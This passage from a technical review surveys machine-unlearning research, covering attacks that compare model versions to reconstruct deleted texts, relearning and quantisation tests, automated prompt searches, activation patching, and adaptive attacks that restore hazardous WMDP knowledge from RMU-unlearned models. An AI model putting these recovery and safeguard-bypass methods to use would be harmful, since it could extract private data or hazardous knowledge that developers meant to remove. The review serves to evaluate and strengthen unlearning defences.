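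Du and colleagues also devised attacks, called TULA, that compare the two versions. In the simplest, the attacker sees one score per text and flags any text whose score changes by more than a chosen amount. The table gives the average number of texts, out of 64 tested, that the attack on Pythia-1.4b correctly identified while making one mistake. All three scores are calculated from $p$, the model's confidence in the text's label.

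| Score | Retraining | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 4.55 | 14.25 | 10.55 |
| $-\ln p$ | 27.55 | 4.70 | 5.85 |
| $\ln(p/(1-p))$ | 4.45 | 18.20 | 21.75 |

Du and colleagues conclude that retraining is more exposed than the approximate methods. That holds for the second score, but under the other two scores retraining looks the safest of the three methods. An attacker who used the best score for each method would still do best against retraining, but would have to identify those scores, for instance by experimenting on shadow models.

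A stronger version of the attack assumes that the attacker sees the model's full numerical output, knows its design and has similar data. The attacker trains a separate classifier for each text on the two outputs and their difference. The attack identified more than 18 per cent of the texts at a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent.

The last attack uses both sets of weights to reconstruct a deleted text. Like Hu and colleagues' attack, it searches for an input whose effect on the weights matches the observed change, but it also assumes that the attacker knows the unlearning method. Words are discrete, so the search adjusts the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model and converts them back into words at the end. Du and colleagues trained each model on 1,000 texts and unlearned one. The attack recovered between 66 and 82 per cent of the words from Pythia-1.4b, depending on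 the method, but only 15 to 47 per cent from OPT-1.3b, often in the wrong order. They tested four approximate methods but not retraining, so the results do not show that retrained language models leak text.

### When a perfectly retrained model still leaks

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, fine-tuned two language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama2-7b, on a collection of texts. To unlearn a tenth of the collection exactly, they restarted from each original model and fine-tuned it on the rest. The attacker has both the model fine-tuned on all the texts and the retrained one, knows the first part of each deleted text and tries to generate the remainder.

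At each step, the attack favours words that the old version considers much likelier than the new one does. If $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the two versions' probabilities for a possible next word, its score is

$$\ln p_{\text{new}} + w\,(\ln p_{\text{old}} - \ln p_{\text{new}})$$

where $w$ controls how strongly the attack exaggerates the difference. It considers only words that the old version finds reasonably likely, which keeps the text coherent.

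Suppose, with invented figures, that a patient's note breaks off after "diagnosed with". The old version gives "flu" a probability of 0.35 and "asthma" 0.30, so on its own it would choose "flu". The new version gives them 0.40 and 0.10. With $w = 2$, the score is the logarithm of $p_{\text{old}}^2/p_{\text{new}}$, which is 0.31 for "flu" and 0.90 for "asthma" before taking the logarithm. The attack therefore chooses "asthma", the word whose probability fell when the developer removed the note.

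The table gives the share of deleted texts whose missing part each approach recovered in full.

| Texts | Model | New version only | Old version only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE (news) | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE (news) | Llama2-7b | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU | Llama2-7b | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biology papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
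| Biology papers | Llama2-7b | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

On a set of invented medical records, where the attacker knew details such as a patient's name and date of birth, the shares were 0, 14 and 21 per cent.

Whether deletion helped the people whose texts were deleted depends on which versions of the model the attacker has. It worked very well against an attacker who had only the new version. An attacker who had saved the old version could already extract some of the texts, and the deletion let them extract more. For news articles and Phi-1.5, the share of texts they could extract more than doubled.

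An attacker who can compare the old and new versions of a model can learn about the deleted texts even when the new version never trained on them and so has no residual memorisation of them. The new version gives the attacker a baseline for working out which of the old version's predictions depended on those texts. Improvements in unlearning that only bring a model closer to retraining cannot remove this leak.

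If an attack uses the model from both before and after unlearning, its success is not by itself evidence of residual memorisation. Running the same attack on a retrained model is a useful check, but even if unlearning leaks more than retraining does, that does not prove residual memorisation. When unlearning takes a single gradient step to remove a photograph, the change in the weights may expose the photograph, however closely the new model matches a retrained one.

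Adding noise during training can limit what the comparison reveals. With differentially private training, Chen and colleagues' attack on logistic regression did little better than guessing. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, enough noise removed most of the extra leakage but left the model barely better than before fine-tuning. Training the new version on unrelated texts as well, up to ten times as much as the deleted data, reduced the leak only slightly.

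### How realistic each kind of access is

Anyone who can use a deployed model can query its current version, so a privacy claim should at least cover attackers with that access. Assuming that they can also access the old version is more controversial. Zheng and colleagues argue that developers usually overwrite the old model, so attackers can rarely compare the two. Chen and colleagues argue, however, that an attacker can query a public service at any time and store the answers. Xue and colleagues add that people who request deletion may need to query both versions to check that it happened.

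Saved outputs are less useful to an attacker than a saved model. A before-and-after membership attack requires someone to have submitted the right record to the model before the developer deleted that record. Wu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could also use saved outputs to extract text, but their method needs the old model's probabilities at every step. If the old model has been withdrawn, the attacker can't get those probabilities once the generated text departs from the saved outputs.

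Most of these experiments also compare model versions that differ only in the deleted data. A commercial update may combine many deletions with new data and a changed training procedure, which should make one person's contribution harder to isolate. These differences don't guarantee safety, but they make Ann's record considerably harder to attack than if the hospital retrained its model only to remove it.

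These obstacles largely disappear when a model's weights are public. Anyone who downloaded the old version can keep it indefinitely and query it without limit. So can a business partner with a copy, or a cloud company that hosts the model, which Hu and colleagues treat as a possible attacker. Even if the developer stops distributing the old version, it cannot remove anything from the copies others already have.

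## Information removed or only hidden in language models

Anyone who has an unlearned language model's weights can train it further or examine its internal calculations. Such tests help to answer a question that the model's replies leave open. Suppose a model used to give the correct founding year of the World Health Organization (WHO), 1948, but after unlearning it replies "I don't know". It could be in any of three states:

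- Removal: the weights no longer hold any information about the year.
- Suppression: the weights still hold the information, but unlearning has stopped the model from stating it.
- Damage: unlearning has harmed the model so badly that it can't answer most questions, whether or not the weights still hold the year.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the WHO example to define removal. Imagine that the founding year could just as well have been 1949, and that the training text would then have said so. Let $Y$ be the year, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

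$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information. Someone who studied the unlearned weights could then only guess which of the two years was right. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

Suppressing information without removing it is sometimes enough. Deeb and Roger accept that preventing misuse may only require making hazardous knowledge hard to access, but they point out that researchers have often overestimated how hard it is to access after suppression. A person who wants their data erased has more reason to insist on removal.

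### What a question-and-answer test misses

A benchmark such as WMDP counts correct answers, and all three states lower the count. Sometimes the score is low enough to suggest that something other than removal has happened. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) tested the unlearning methods RMU and LLMU and found that simple changes to the prompts raised accuracy on unlearning benchmarks by up to 1,750 per cent. An increase of that size multiplies accuracy by 18.5, so the accuracy beforehand cannot have been above 5.4 per cent. Guessing on a test with four options gives 25 per cent, so a score far below that would suggest that the model was not giving usable answers, which can happen even if it still has the information.

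*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests miss some of the damage from methods such as NPO and are a poor test of methods that train a model to refuse. A model that can no longer write a coherent paragraph may still choose the right option. The study recommends adding questions that the model must answer in its own words.

*LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker et al., 2024) reports that simple changes to several popular benchmarks led to different verdicts on the same methods. Some supposedly removed information became accessible again, and some knowledge the models should have kept was much more damaged than the original scores indicated. The verdicts were especially sensitive to changes that linked forgotten and retained material.

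Benchmarks usually test forgotten and retained information in separate questions. A model that refuses to answer whenever a forgotten author's name appears would get a perfect score if every question concerned a single author. But it may refuse to answer either part of a message that asks about both a forgotten author and a retained one. Thaker and colleagues say they do not mean to discredit any particular benchmark, because many share the properties that exaggerate progress.

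### The Harry Potter case

The best-known disputed success is a version of Meta's Llama2-7b that Microsoft researchers released in October 2023. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) set out to make the model forget the Harry Potter books. The unlearning took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for the original training.

Their method teaches the model what it might have written if it had never read the books:

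1. Train a copy of the model further on the books, so that it favours Harry Potter words even more strongly.
2. Have GPT-4 list distinctive terms and suggest ordinary replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". This produced a dictionary of about 1,500 terms.
3. Replace the terms in the books and record which next words the original model predicts for the altered text.
4. Lower the scores of any words that the further-trained copy favours more than the original model does.
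5. Train the original model to make the resulting predictions when it reads the unaltered books.

If $v$ is the original model's score for a possible next word and $v_r$ is the further-trained copy's score, the fourth step computes

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v - 5\,\max(0,\; v_r - v)$$

After this training, the model continued "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". Eldan and Russinovich gave it 300 prompts about the books and scored how much familiarity its continuations showed. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell by at most 2.6 percentage points. They concluded that the training had effectively erased the model's ability to recall the books.

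In "Who's Harry Potter?", Eldan and Russinovich tried to make a language model forget the Harry Potter books. They found a few leaks, including the books' insult for people with non-magical parents, but thought that these showed only the kind of knowledge found on Wikipedia. They also warned that their tests might miss more adversarial ways of extracting information, and published the model so that others could try.

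*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested the unlearned model by translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian, using prompts designed to get around restrictions, and supplying a summary of the plot. Some of these changes raised the model's familiarity score, but it stayed below the original model's, so the unlearning had clearly had an effect.

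Lynch and colleagues got a different result when they replaced the familiarity score with 1,239 trivia questions. A model gets a high familiarity score by writing words specific to Harry Potter, which is exactly what Eldan and Russinovich had trained their model not to do. On the trivia questions, the unlearned model did nearly as well as the original when it only had to choose between two answers by letter, and slightly better than the original when it had to write a short answer.

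Lynch and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from a model's activations. For the easier questions, probes worked as well on the unlearned model as on the original. This is weaker evidence than the trivia scores because some wrong options were so implausible that a model could reject them without having been trained on the books. Lynch and colleagues had no version of Llama trained without Harry Potter, so they could not measure how often this happened. But the trivia scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that the model could no longer recall the books.

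The unlearning also reduced the model's familiarity with related topics. Lynch and colleagues tested five and found a drop in four, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. The general benchmarks in the original study did not cover such closely related knowledge.

Other researchers recovered basic facts with even less effort. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that, after an apparently successful attempt at unlearning, a model still answered correctly when asked in Russian who Harry Potter was. This is consistent with the low Russian scores that Lynch and colleagues obtained, because identifying a famous character is much easier than continuing a scene from the books.

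The Harry Potter books were still a common test case in 2025. In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le (2025) automated the search for leaks with LURK, a tool that generates text to add to the end of a question. Even models that had been judged successfully unlearned revealed distinctive details of the books. The 2023 model was therefore not the only one whose original tests had missed information that indirect questions could reach.

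### Whether further training restores or teaches

A relearning attack briefly trains an unlearned model on new text and checks whether the removed information returns. Shengyuan Hu and colleagues showed in 2024 that the new text need not contain that information. After training on general encyclopaedic facts about Harry Potter, an unlearned model again produced passages from the books word for word. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* also found that training on harmless data undid the effects of unlearning.

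The result is harder to interpret when the new text resembles the removed text. Lynch and colleagues trained the Harry Potter model on 800 sentences from the first three books, then separately on 8,000, about a tenth of the series. Training on 8,000 sentences brought its familiarity score close to the original model's. The model could not have copied every answer from those sentences, because the test covers the whole series. But a model can learn a great deal about the characters and their world from 8,000 sentences, so one that had never seen the books would also have improved.

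Deeb and Roger designed a test to separate recovery from teaching. They choose facts that are independent of one another, so that learning some does not help anyone to guess the rest:

1. Divide the facts at random into two groups, $T$ and $V$.
2. Unlearn both groups.
3. Train the unlearned model on the facts in $T$.
4. Test it on the facts in $V$.

If the model was trained on the years of some historical events and then correctly dates others, the answers must have come from information already in its weights. That training presumably reverses a general tendency to withhold such facts.

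Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, with 628 multiple-choice questions in $T$ and 157 in $V$. The facts came from three sets that the model had learned during its original training: the years of major twentieth-century events, general knowledge, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They tried to remove the facts with RMU, with training on incorrect answers, and with gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Their main comparison included only unlearning that reduced the model's accuracy on retained questions by at most 5 per cent.

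They measured success by the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy on } V \text{ after training on } T}{\text{original model's accuracy on } V \text{ after training on } T}$$

For facts from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method. This rate overstates how much information remained, because guessing also produces correct answers. If the original model scored 80 per cent on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of about 70. Guessing gives 25, so the unlearned model would have recovered about 45 of the 55 points above chance, or 83 per cent, which is still most of the information.

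Stronger unlearning can badly damage a model without removing the targeted information. When Deeb and Roger used RMU so aggressively that accuracy on retained questions fell to 25 per cent, training on $T$ still restored much of the accuracy on the forgotten dates.

They also checked the test on a case where the answer was known. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the layers that had learned them were untouched. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and the test brought it back to 83 per cent. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2 per cent after the same kind of training, so the facts in $T$ contained almost no information about those in $V$.

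The outcome was different when Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays and then used the ordinary methods to remove them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35 per cent for the other two methods, close to what a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would achieve. Facts learned in a short final phase of training may be easier to remove, though Deeb and Roger used only one dataset of this kind. Benchmarks such as TOFU teach the model fictitious facts in such a phase, so they could make a method look more reliable than it would be on facts from the original training.

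A low recovery rate would not prove removal either. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that recovering some facts would not help recover the others. The test also requires independent facts, which makes it unsuitable for skills such as programming. Some newer methods are designed to resist relearning, so failure to recover the facts may only mean that the training was too short or used the wrong settings.

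### How rounding can undo unlearning

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model needs less memory. With 4 bits, each weight in a group that shares a scale can take only 16 values. Many people run quantised models to save money, so unlearned information could return without a deliberate attack.

Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that many unlearning methods only hide information. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their other abilities retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and 83 per cent after 4-bit quantisation.

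The proposed explanation is that such methods change the weights very little, because larger changes would harm the model's other abilities. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning changes a weight from 0.32 to 0.31. Both round to 0.3, so the change disappears. If unlearning moves each weight by a hundredth of the gap between permitted values, only about one weight in a hundred will round differently. Those weights move by the full gap, so the two rounded models are similar but not identical.

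Quantisation provides cleaner evidence than relearning in one respect, because rounding the weights uses no text and so cannot add information about the forget set. If a specific answer that would be very hard to guess returns after rounding, the information must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, measured the share of apparently forgotten answers that returned after quantisation and found large differences between unlearning methods. For direct questions to Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 86 per cent with gradient ascent, 82 per cent with NPO, 59 per cent with RMU and 4 per cent with PALU, a method that makes the model uncertain about the opening words of a forgotten answer. On the larger Qwen3-32B, it was 78 per cent with gradient ascent, 18 per cent with RMU and zero with PALU.

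PALU was much harder to reverse than RMU, but on one of the two datasets, the Llama model unlearned with PALU kept only half of its original score on a general test of reasoning. The model unlearned with RMU kept 99 per cent. A low recovery rate may therefore be partly the result of damage to the model's general abilities.

### Asking in other ways

An attacker who can only send questions to a model may still reach suppressed information indirectly. Qian and colleagues tested this with questions that combine several facts. For example, if a model has unlearned that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, a tester can ask which continent his country of citizenship is in. The model could reach the answer "Europe" by combining the supposedly forgotten fact with France's location, without stating that he was a French citizen.

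They built questions with six logical structures from facts in the Harry Potter books and Wikidata, a public database. They applied six unlearning methods to three language models, and the table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each figure is the percentage by which accuracy fell after unlearning, so a higher figure means more forgetting. Chain questions are like the one about Louis Joseph. Elimination questions require the model to rule out alternatives, and backward questions require it to reason from a false consequence to a false premise.

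| Method | Direct | Chain | Elimination | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| PALU | 21.0 | 11.3 | 78.6 | 14.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |

The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. It looks fairly effective on direct and chain questions, but it reduced accuracy on backward questions by little more than a quarter. PALU and RMU were weaker on direct questions, where they reduced accuracy far less than on elimination questions. A benchmark that used only one type of question could therefore rank the methods very differently depending on which type it used.

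Some of the remaining accuracy may not come from the forgotten facts. There are far fewer continents than countries, so "Europe" is an easier guess than "France", and a French-sounding name might be enough of a clue. Qian and colleagues did not test models that had never learned the facts, which would have shown how often a model can answer correctly without them.

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to search for questions that draw out the removed answer, rather than relying on questions written in advance. This model receives the original question, the removed answer and the results of earlier attempts, and generates new wordings. A judge scores how much of the answer each reply reveals, and the next round builds on the most successful wordings. The search makes up to 4,220 attempts per question.

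The table shows the percentage of 400 TOFU questions for which each approach recovered the removed answer from a small Llama model. The middle column comes from sampling 1,000 replies without adapting the wording.

| Method | Original question | 1,000 replies | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 |
| SimNPO | 2.00 | 45.25 | 60.00 |
| RMU | 0.25 | 1.75 | 16.50 |
| IdkDPO | 0.00 | 4.75 | 22.00 |
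| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 1.75 | 8.25 |

SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, and IdkDPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer. IdkDPO looks perfect when tested with the original questions, but REBEL obtained more than a fifth of the answers from it. REBEL made about four times as many attempts as the sampling approach, so better wording may not explain all of the difference between the last two columns.

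These percentages do not directly measure what remained in the weights. The searching model knew the answer and sometimes revealed it, despite instructions not to. In one published example, the answer was that a fictitious author grew up in Karachi, and the successful prompt mentioned a childhood in Karachi. A prompt like this could make a model that had never heard of the author appear to know where she grew up. In this case, the unlearned model had already named the city in reply to the original question, but the judge had not counted this as a leak.

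The problem is worse for multiple-choice questions. On 100 WMDP biology questions, REBEL's success rate ranged from 31 to 93 per cent, depending on the unlearning method. An attack on a question succeeded if the model gave the correct option the highest probability for any of the wordings. With thousands of attempts, the search might steer even a model without the relevant knowledge towards one of four options. In another published example, the reworded question asked about a different biological effect from the original, so the expected option was not necessarily the right answer.

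Rybak and colleagues did not test a model trained without the fictitious TOFU authors, which would have shown how often the search succeeds when there is nothing to find. Even so, their results show that a score of zero on the original questions is a poor guide to how a model responds to other wordings. On the WMDP questions, NPO and SimNPO had similar scores and relearned at similar speeds, yet REBEL succeeded on 60 per cent of questions after NPO and 33 per cent after SimNPO. On TOFU, REBEL succeeded more often after SimNPO than after NPO.

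### Patching one model's calculations into another

Researchers can also look for information inside the network without relying on the model's output. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which passes its activations to the next. Activation patching copies activations from one model into another at a chosen layer, and the second model then completes the computation.

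Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use the original model as the receiver, because it can still use the information if the activations contain it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give the original model a question and record the probability that it assigns to the key words of the correct answer.
2. Replace its activations at one layer with those of a retrained model. The average log-probability of the key words falls by an amount $\Delta_{\text{ret}}$, which shows how much this layer depends on information that the retrained model lacks.
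3. Repeat the replacement with the unlearned model's activations, which gives a second fall, $\Delta_{\text{unl}}$.
4. Do this for every layer and combine the results, ignoring layers where $\Delta_{\text{ret}}$ is 0.05 or less.

The score for one question is

$$\frac{\sum \Delta_{\text{ret}} \times r}{\sum \Delta_{\text{ret}}}, \qquad r = \frac{\Delta_{\text{unl}}}{\Delta_{\text{ret}}} \text{, limited to the range from 0 to 1}$$

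The score is 0 if the original model can use the unlearned model's activations as well as its own, and 1 if those activations help it as little as the retrained model's do.

In one example, an IdkDPO model had apparently forgotten that a fictitious author wrote historical fiction. Patching in the retrained model's activations at layer 13 lowered the log-probability of the answer by 1.30, cutting each word's probability to about 27 per cent of its previous value. Patching in the unlearned model's activations lowered the log-probability by only 0.30, leaving each word's probability at 74 per cent of its previous value. The overall score was 0.21, so most of the information was still usable.

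A simpler technique, the logit lens, gave a misleading result for the same question. It converts a layer's activations directly into predictions of the next word, and by this measure the fact was 80 per cent erased. Lee, Kim and Jo suggest that unlearning had changed the form in which the model stored the information, so the logit lens could no longer decode it even though the original model's remaining layers could.

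Lee, Kim and Jo validated their measure on 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it. Given one model of each kind, the measure ranked them correctly 97.1 per cent of the time, a modest improvement on the 94.7 per cent for the best measure based on outputs. But in tests on 150 unlearned models, the output-based measure was far less stable than theirs when they briefly trained the models on the forget set again.

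The method also shows which facts a model has lost. In a model trained to reply "I don't know", the average score for information loss was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for names, book titles and other kinds of answer. For most questions, the training changed the reply but removed almost none of the information.

Activation patching is good at detecting suppression but cannot distinguish removal from damage. If unlearning has turned a model's activations into noise, the original model can't use them, and the score is 1. A tester must therefore also check the model's general abilities. The full method needs a retrained model, although Lee, Kim and Jo ranked the 150 unlearned models in nearly the same order without one. They have tested the method only on TOFU, with facts that the models learned by fine-tuning.

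### Measuring how widely unlearning changed a model

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, address the problem of damage. Their method, TRIAGE, estimates how strongly a small adjustment to each weight would affect the model's loss on a given collection of text, then measures how far this pattern of sensitivity changed during unlearning. It does this for three collections: text the model should forget, text on related subjects that it should remember, and general text. If unlearning was precise, the pattern should change mainly for the text the model should forget.

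They applied 12 methods to Llama-3.1-8B, using hazardous material from WMDP. For five of them, the table shows the percentage change in sensitivity and the percentage fall in accuracy on the hazardous questions. Adaptive RMU is a variant of RMU, DPO trains the model to prefer other answers, and RSV is another recent method.

| Method | Text to forget | Related text | General text | Fall in accuracy |
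|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSV | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.23 | −0.5 |
| RMU | 7.05 | 6.04 | 0.24 | 48.4 |
| Adaptive RMU | 6.43 | 6.62 | 0.50 | 53.9 |
| DPO | 7.60 | 17.82 | 0.22 | 9.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17 | 6.86 | 15.26 | 55.1 |

RMU, adaptive RMU and gradient ascent led to similar accuracy on the hazardous questions, but gradient ascent affected general text most of all. The estimate of 15.26 is uncertain because it varied widely between samples of text, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, also showed damage. On general text, it rose roughly a thousandfold after gradient ascent and did not change after RMU.

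RSV and two other methods hardly changed the model and barely reduced its accuracy. They failed to unlearn the material, so they are not examples of a tiny change hiding a lot of knowledge.

Ataee and Triantafillou then ran the same relearning attack on 11 of the 12 unlearned models. Accuracy on the hazardous questions rose by 27 percentage points after RMU and by 30 after adaptive RMU, which is strong evidence of suppression. It rose by at most about one point in the models that gradient ascent and similar methods had wrecked. A tester who looked only at the relearning results would therefore judge the wrecked models the most secure. Accuracy also hardly changed in the models that had forgotten nothing, since there was nothing to restore.

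A change in sensitivity does not show whether information has been removed. RMU changed the model noticeably, yet much of the accuracy soon returned. A very small change does not always mean that unlearning failed, either. On TOFU, most methods hardly altered the pattern, possibly because removing a few recently learned facts requires little change. The results also depended on the model. RMU clearly altered the Llama model but had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B.

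## Attacks fitted to a method and the repairs that follow

Rounding a model's weights or rewording a question can expose a poor unlearning method even if the tester doesn't know how the method works. To design an adaptive attack, the tester instead studies what the method changes in the model, then looks for a way to avoid or reverse that change.

Attackers have an advantage because they act second. Designers can test a method only against the attacks they know at publication, while an attacker can read the published description and take years to respond. The designers can then improve the method, but not the models that developers have already released. Several defences against adversarial images failed in this way.

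Passing a test is also weaker evidence if the designers tuned the method to that test. Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of leaky methods. A designer who tries ten leaky variants, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, has a 65 per cent chance that at least one will pass. If half of all designers start from a sound approach and half from a leaky one, and each publishes a variant only if it passes, about 60 per cent of the published methods will be sound. If each designer had only one attempt, about 90 per cent would be. A method designed around a known attack can also fail against that same attack, as Hayes and colleagues found when they tried to hide random strings from U-LiRA.

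### RMU and hazardous knowledge

RMU's designers reported that it reduced accuracy on the hazardous WMDP questions almost to chance. It also withstood probes of the model's activations and an automated search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions. The designers acknowledged that further training on the hazardous texts could undo it, and aimed to protect only against attackers who can query the model but not see its weights.

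In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined the published RMU version of the language model Zephyr-7B, this time assuming that the attacker has the weights. For comparison, they trained one version with NPO and another to refuse questions on the same topics, as in ordinary safety training.

The standard prompt search had failed because RMU fills the model's activations with noise once the model detects hazardous text, and this noise disrupts the search. Łucki and colleagues adjusted the search to account for the noise. They also estimated the direction in which unlearning had shifted the activations at each layer, and cancelled the shift while the model ran. Finally, they trained the model briefly on ten examples from the retain set. The table shows the percentage of WMDP biology questions each model then answered correctly.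 The original model scored 64.4%.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Adjusted prompt search | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Cancelling the shift in activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Training on ten retained examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

Cancelling the shift restored RMU's accuracy completely, even though it leaves the weights unchanged and so cannot teach the model anything. The ten retained examples contained little or no information about the hazardous questions. All three attacks recovered more from RMU than from refusal training, which nobody claims removes knowledge. NPO resisted the attacks best, but it reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test by six percentage points, compared with one for RMU.

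These results refute the idea that RMU removes hazardous knowledge from the weights. They do not show that someone who can only query a hosted model could extract it, since all three attacks require the weights at some stage. High multiple-choice scores may also exaggerate how useful the recovered model is. With some of the prompts Łucki and colleagues found, the model chose the right options but could not hold a conversation.

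Two repairs build on RMU. Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the model's activations during unlearning, so that the model learns to withhold hazardous knowledge despite the disturbance. Tampering attack resistance (TAR) simulates an attacker's further training and adjusts the model to withstand it. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve methods, including both repairs, on WMDP's biology questions. TAR made RMU more resistant to further training but made the model markedly worse at general tasks that require it to write out an answer. LAT brought no consistent improvement.

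### Optimised prompts and latent adversarial unlearning

Gradient ascent and NPO went through a similar sequence. In *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024) used NPO to make each of ten copies of Llama-3-8B forget a different subject from RWKU, a benchmark of knowledge about real people such as Stephen King. They then ran an automated search for text that would make the forgotten answer more likely when added to a question.

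They report that the search recovered the unlearned knowledge in 55.2 per cent of questions, but this figure appears to be an average score for how much of the correct answer's wording the replies contained, not a share of questions. The score was about 40 without any attack, and the search added at most 15.25 points. Most of the 55.2 therefore reflects incomplete unlearning that ordinary questions would also have revealed.

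The search still worked when the attacker did not have the unlearned model. Text optimised on the original model worked almost as well on the unlearned one, so keeping the unlearned weights secret offers little protection if the original weights are public. The attack was weaker when the attacker did not know the test questions in advance.

Yuan and colleagues answered their own attack with latent adversarial unlearning (LAU). Searching for the worst possible prompt at every training step would be slow, so LAU searches for the worst small change to the activations at one layer instead. If $L$ is the model's loss on the forgotten answer, $\theta$ its weights and $\delta$ the change to the activations, the training aims for

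$$\max_{\theta}\; \min_{\|\delta\| \le \kappa} L(\theta, \delta)$$

where κ limits the size of the change. The inner step finds the change that makes the answer easiest to recall, and the outer step adjusts the weights so that recall fails even then.

Adding LAU to NPO lowered Llama-3-8B's score on knowledge it was meant to forget from 40.3 to 15.5. The original model scored 76.9. The score on hand-written adversarial questions also fell, from 35.3 to 12.0, which suggests that the improvement was not limited to the automated search. But the model also lost related knowledge that it should have kept, and its score on that knowledge fell from 75.1 to 63.3. When LAU was added to plain gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, the score for related knowledge fell from 41.4 to 24.3.

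Yuan and colleagues then repeated their prompt search, which raised the score nearly twice as much on models without LAU as on models with it. This is an improvement, but the test used the attack that LAU was meant to stop. The results for LAT, which applies a similar idea to RMU, are a reason for caution, although a repair that fails with RMU could still work with NPO.

Prompts are also a limited kind of attack. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Deeb and Roger's relearning test, which trains the model on some of the facts it was meant to forget and tests it on others. This retraining raised accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 25.1 to 57.0 per cent for the model unlearned with gradient ascent, and from 23.9 to 57.1 per cent for the one unlearned with NPO. The original model scored 57.6 per cent.

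### Making relearning harder

Attempts to prevent such recovery include min–max training, of which TAR is an example, and flat-minimum training. The second looks for weights at which the model does badly on the forget set and would still do badly after any small change to the weights. If $F$ measures how well the model does on the forget set, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} F(\theta + \epsilon)$$

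where ε is a change to the weights and ρ its maximum size. An attacker who trains for long enough can move the weights further than ρ, so this protects against small changes only.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied relearning in image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. They trained a model on CIFAR-10 and unlearned 500 unusual photographs of aeroplanes. A model retrained without these photographs correctly classified about half of them, and so did models unlearned with several approximate methods. After further training on the retain set alone, accuracy on the forgotten photographs rose to nearly 100 per cent in the unlearned models but stayed at 50 per cent in the retrained one.

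The further training included none of the forgotten photographs, and the retrained model shows that the retained photographs did not teach the models to recognise the forgotten ones. The unlearned models must therefore have kept information about the forgotten photographs. The unlearned and retrained models behaved alike on typical photographs, so an experiment on randomly chosen ones could easily have missed the effect.

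Siddiqui and colleagues also added TAR to models that had already undergone unlearning, and it made them no more resistant. Two properties of the weights did predict resistance: the distance between the weights before and after unlearning, and whether the model's performance collapses partway along a straight line from the old weights to the new ones. If performance does not collapse, further training may easily undo the unlearning.

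Their repair pushes the model's weights away from their original values during unlearning. They report that it resists relearning much better than methods that target only a model's outputs or activations. However, reordering a network's neurons also moves its weights, so distance does not prove removal. A method that aims for distance still has to pass a relearning test.

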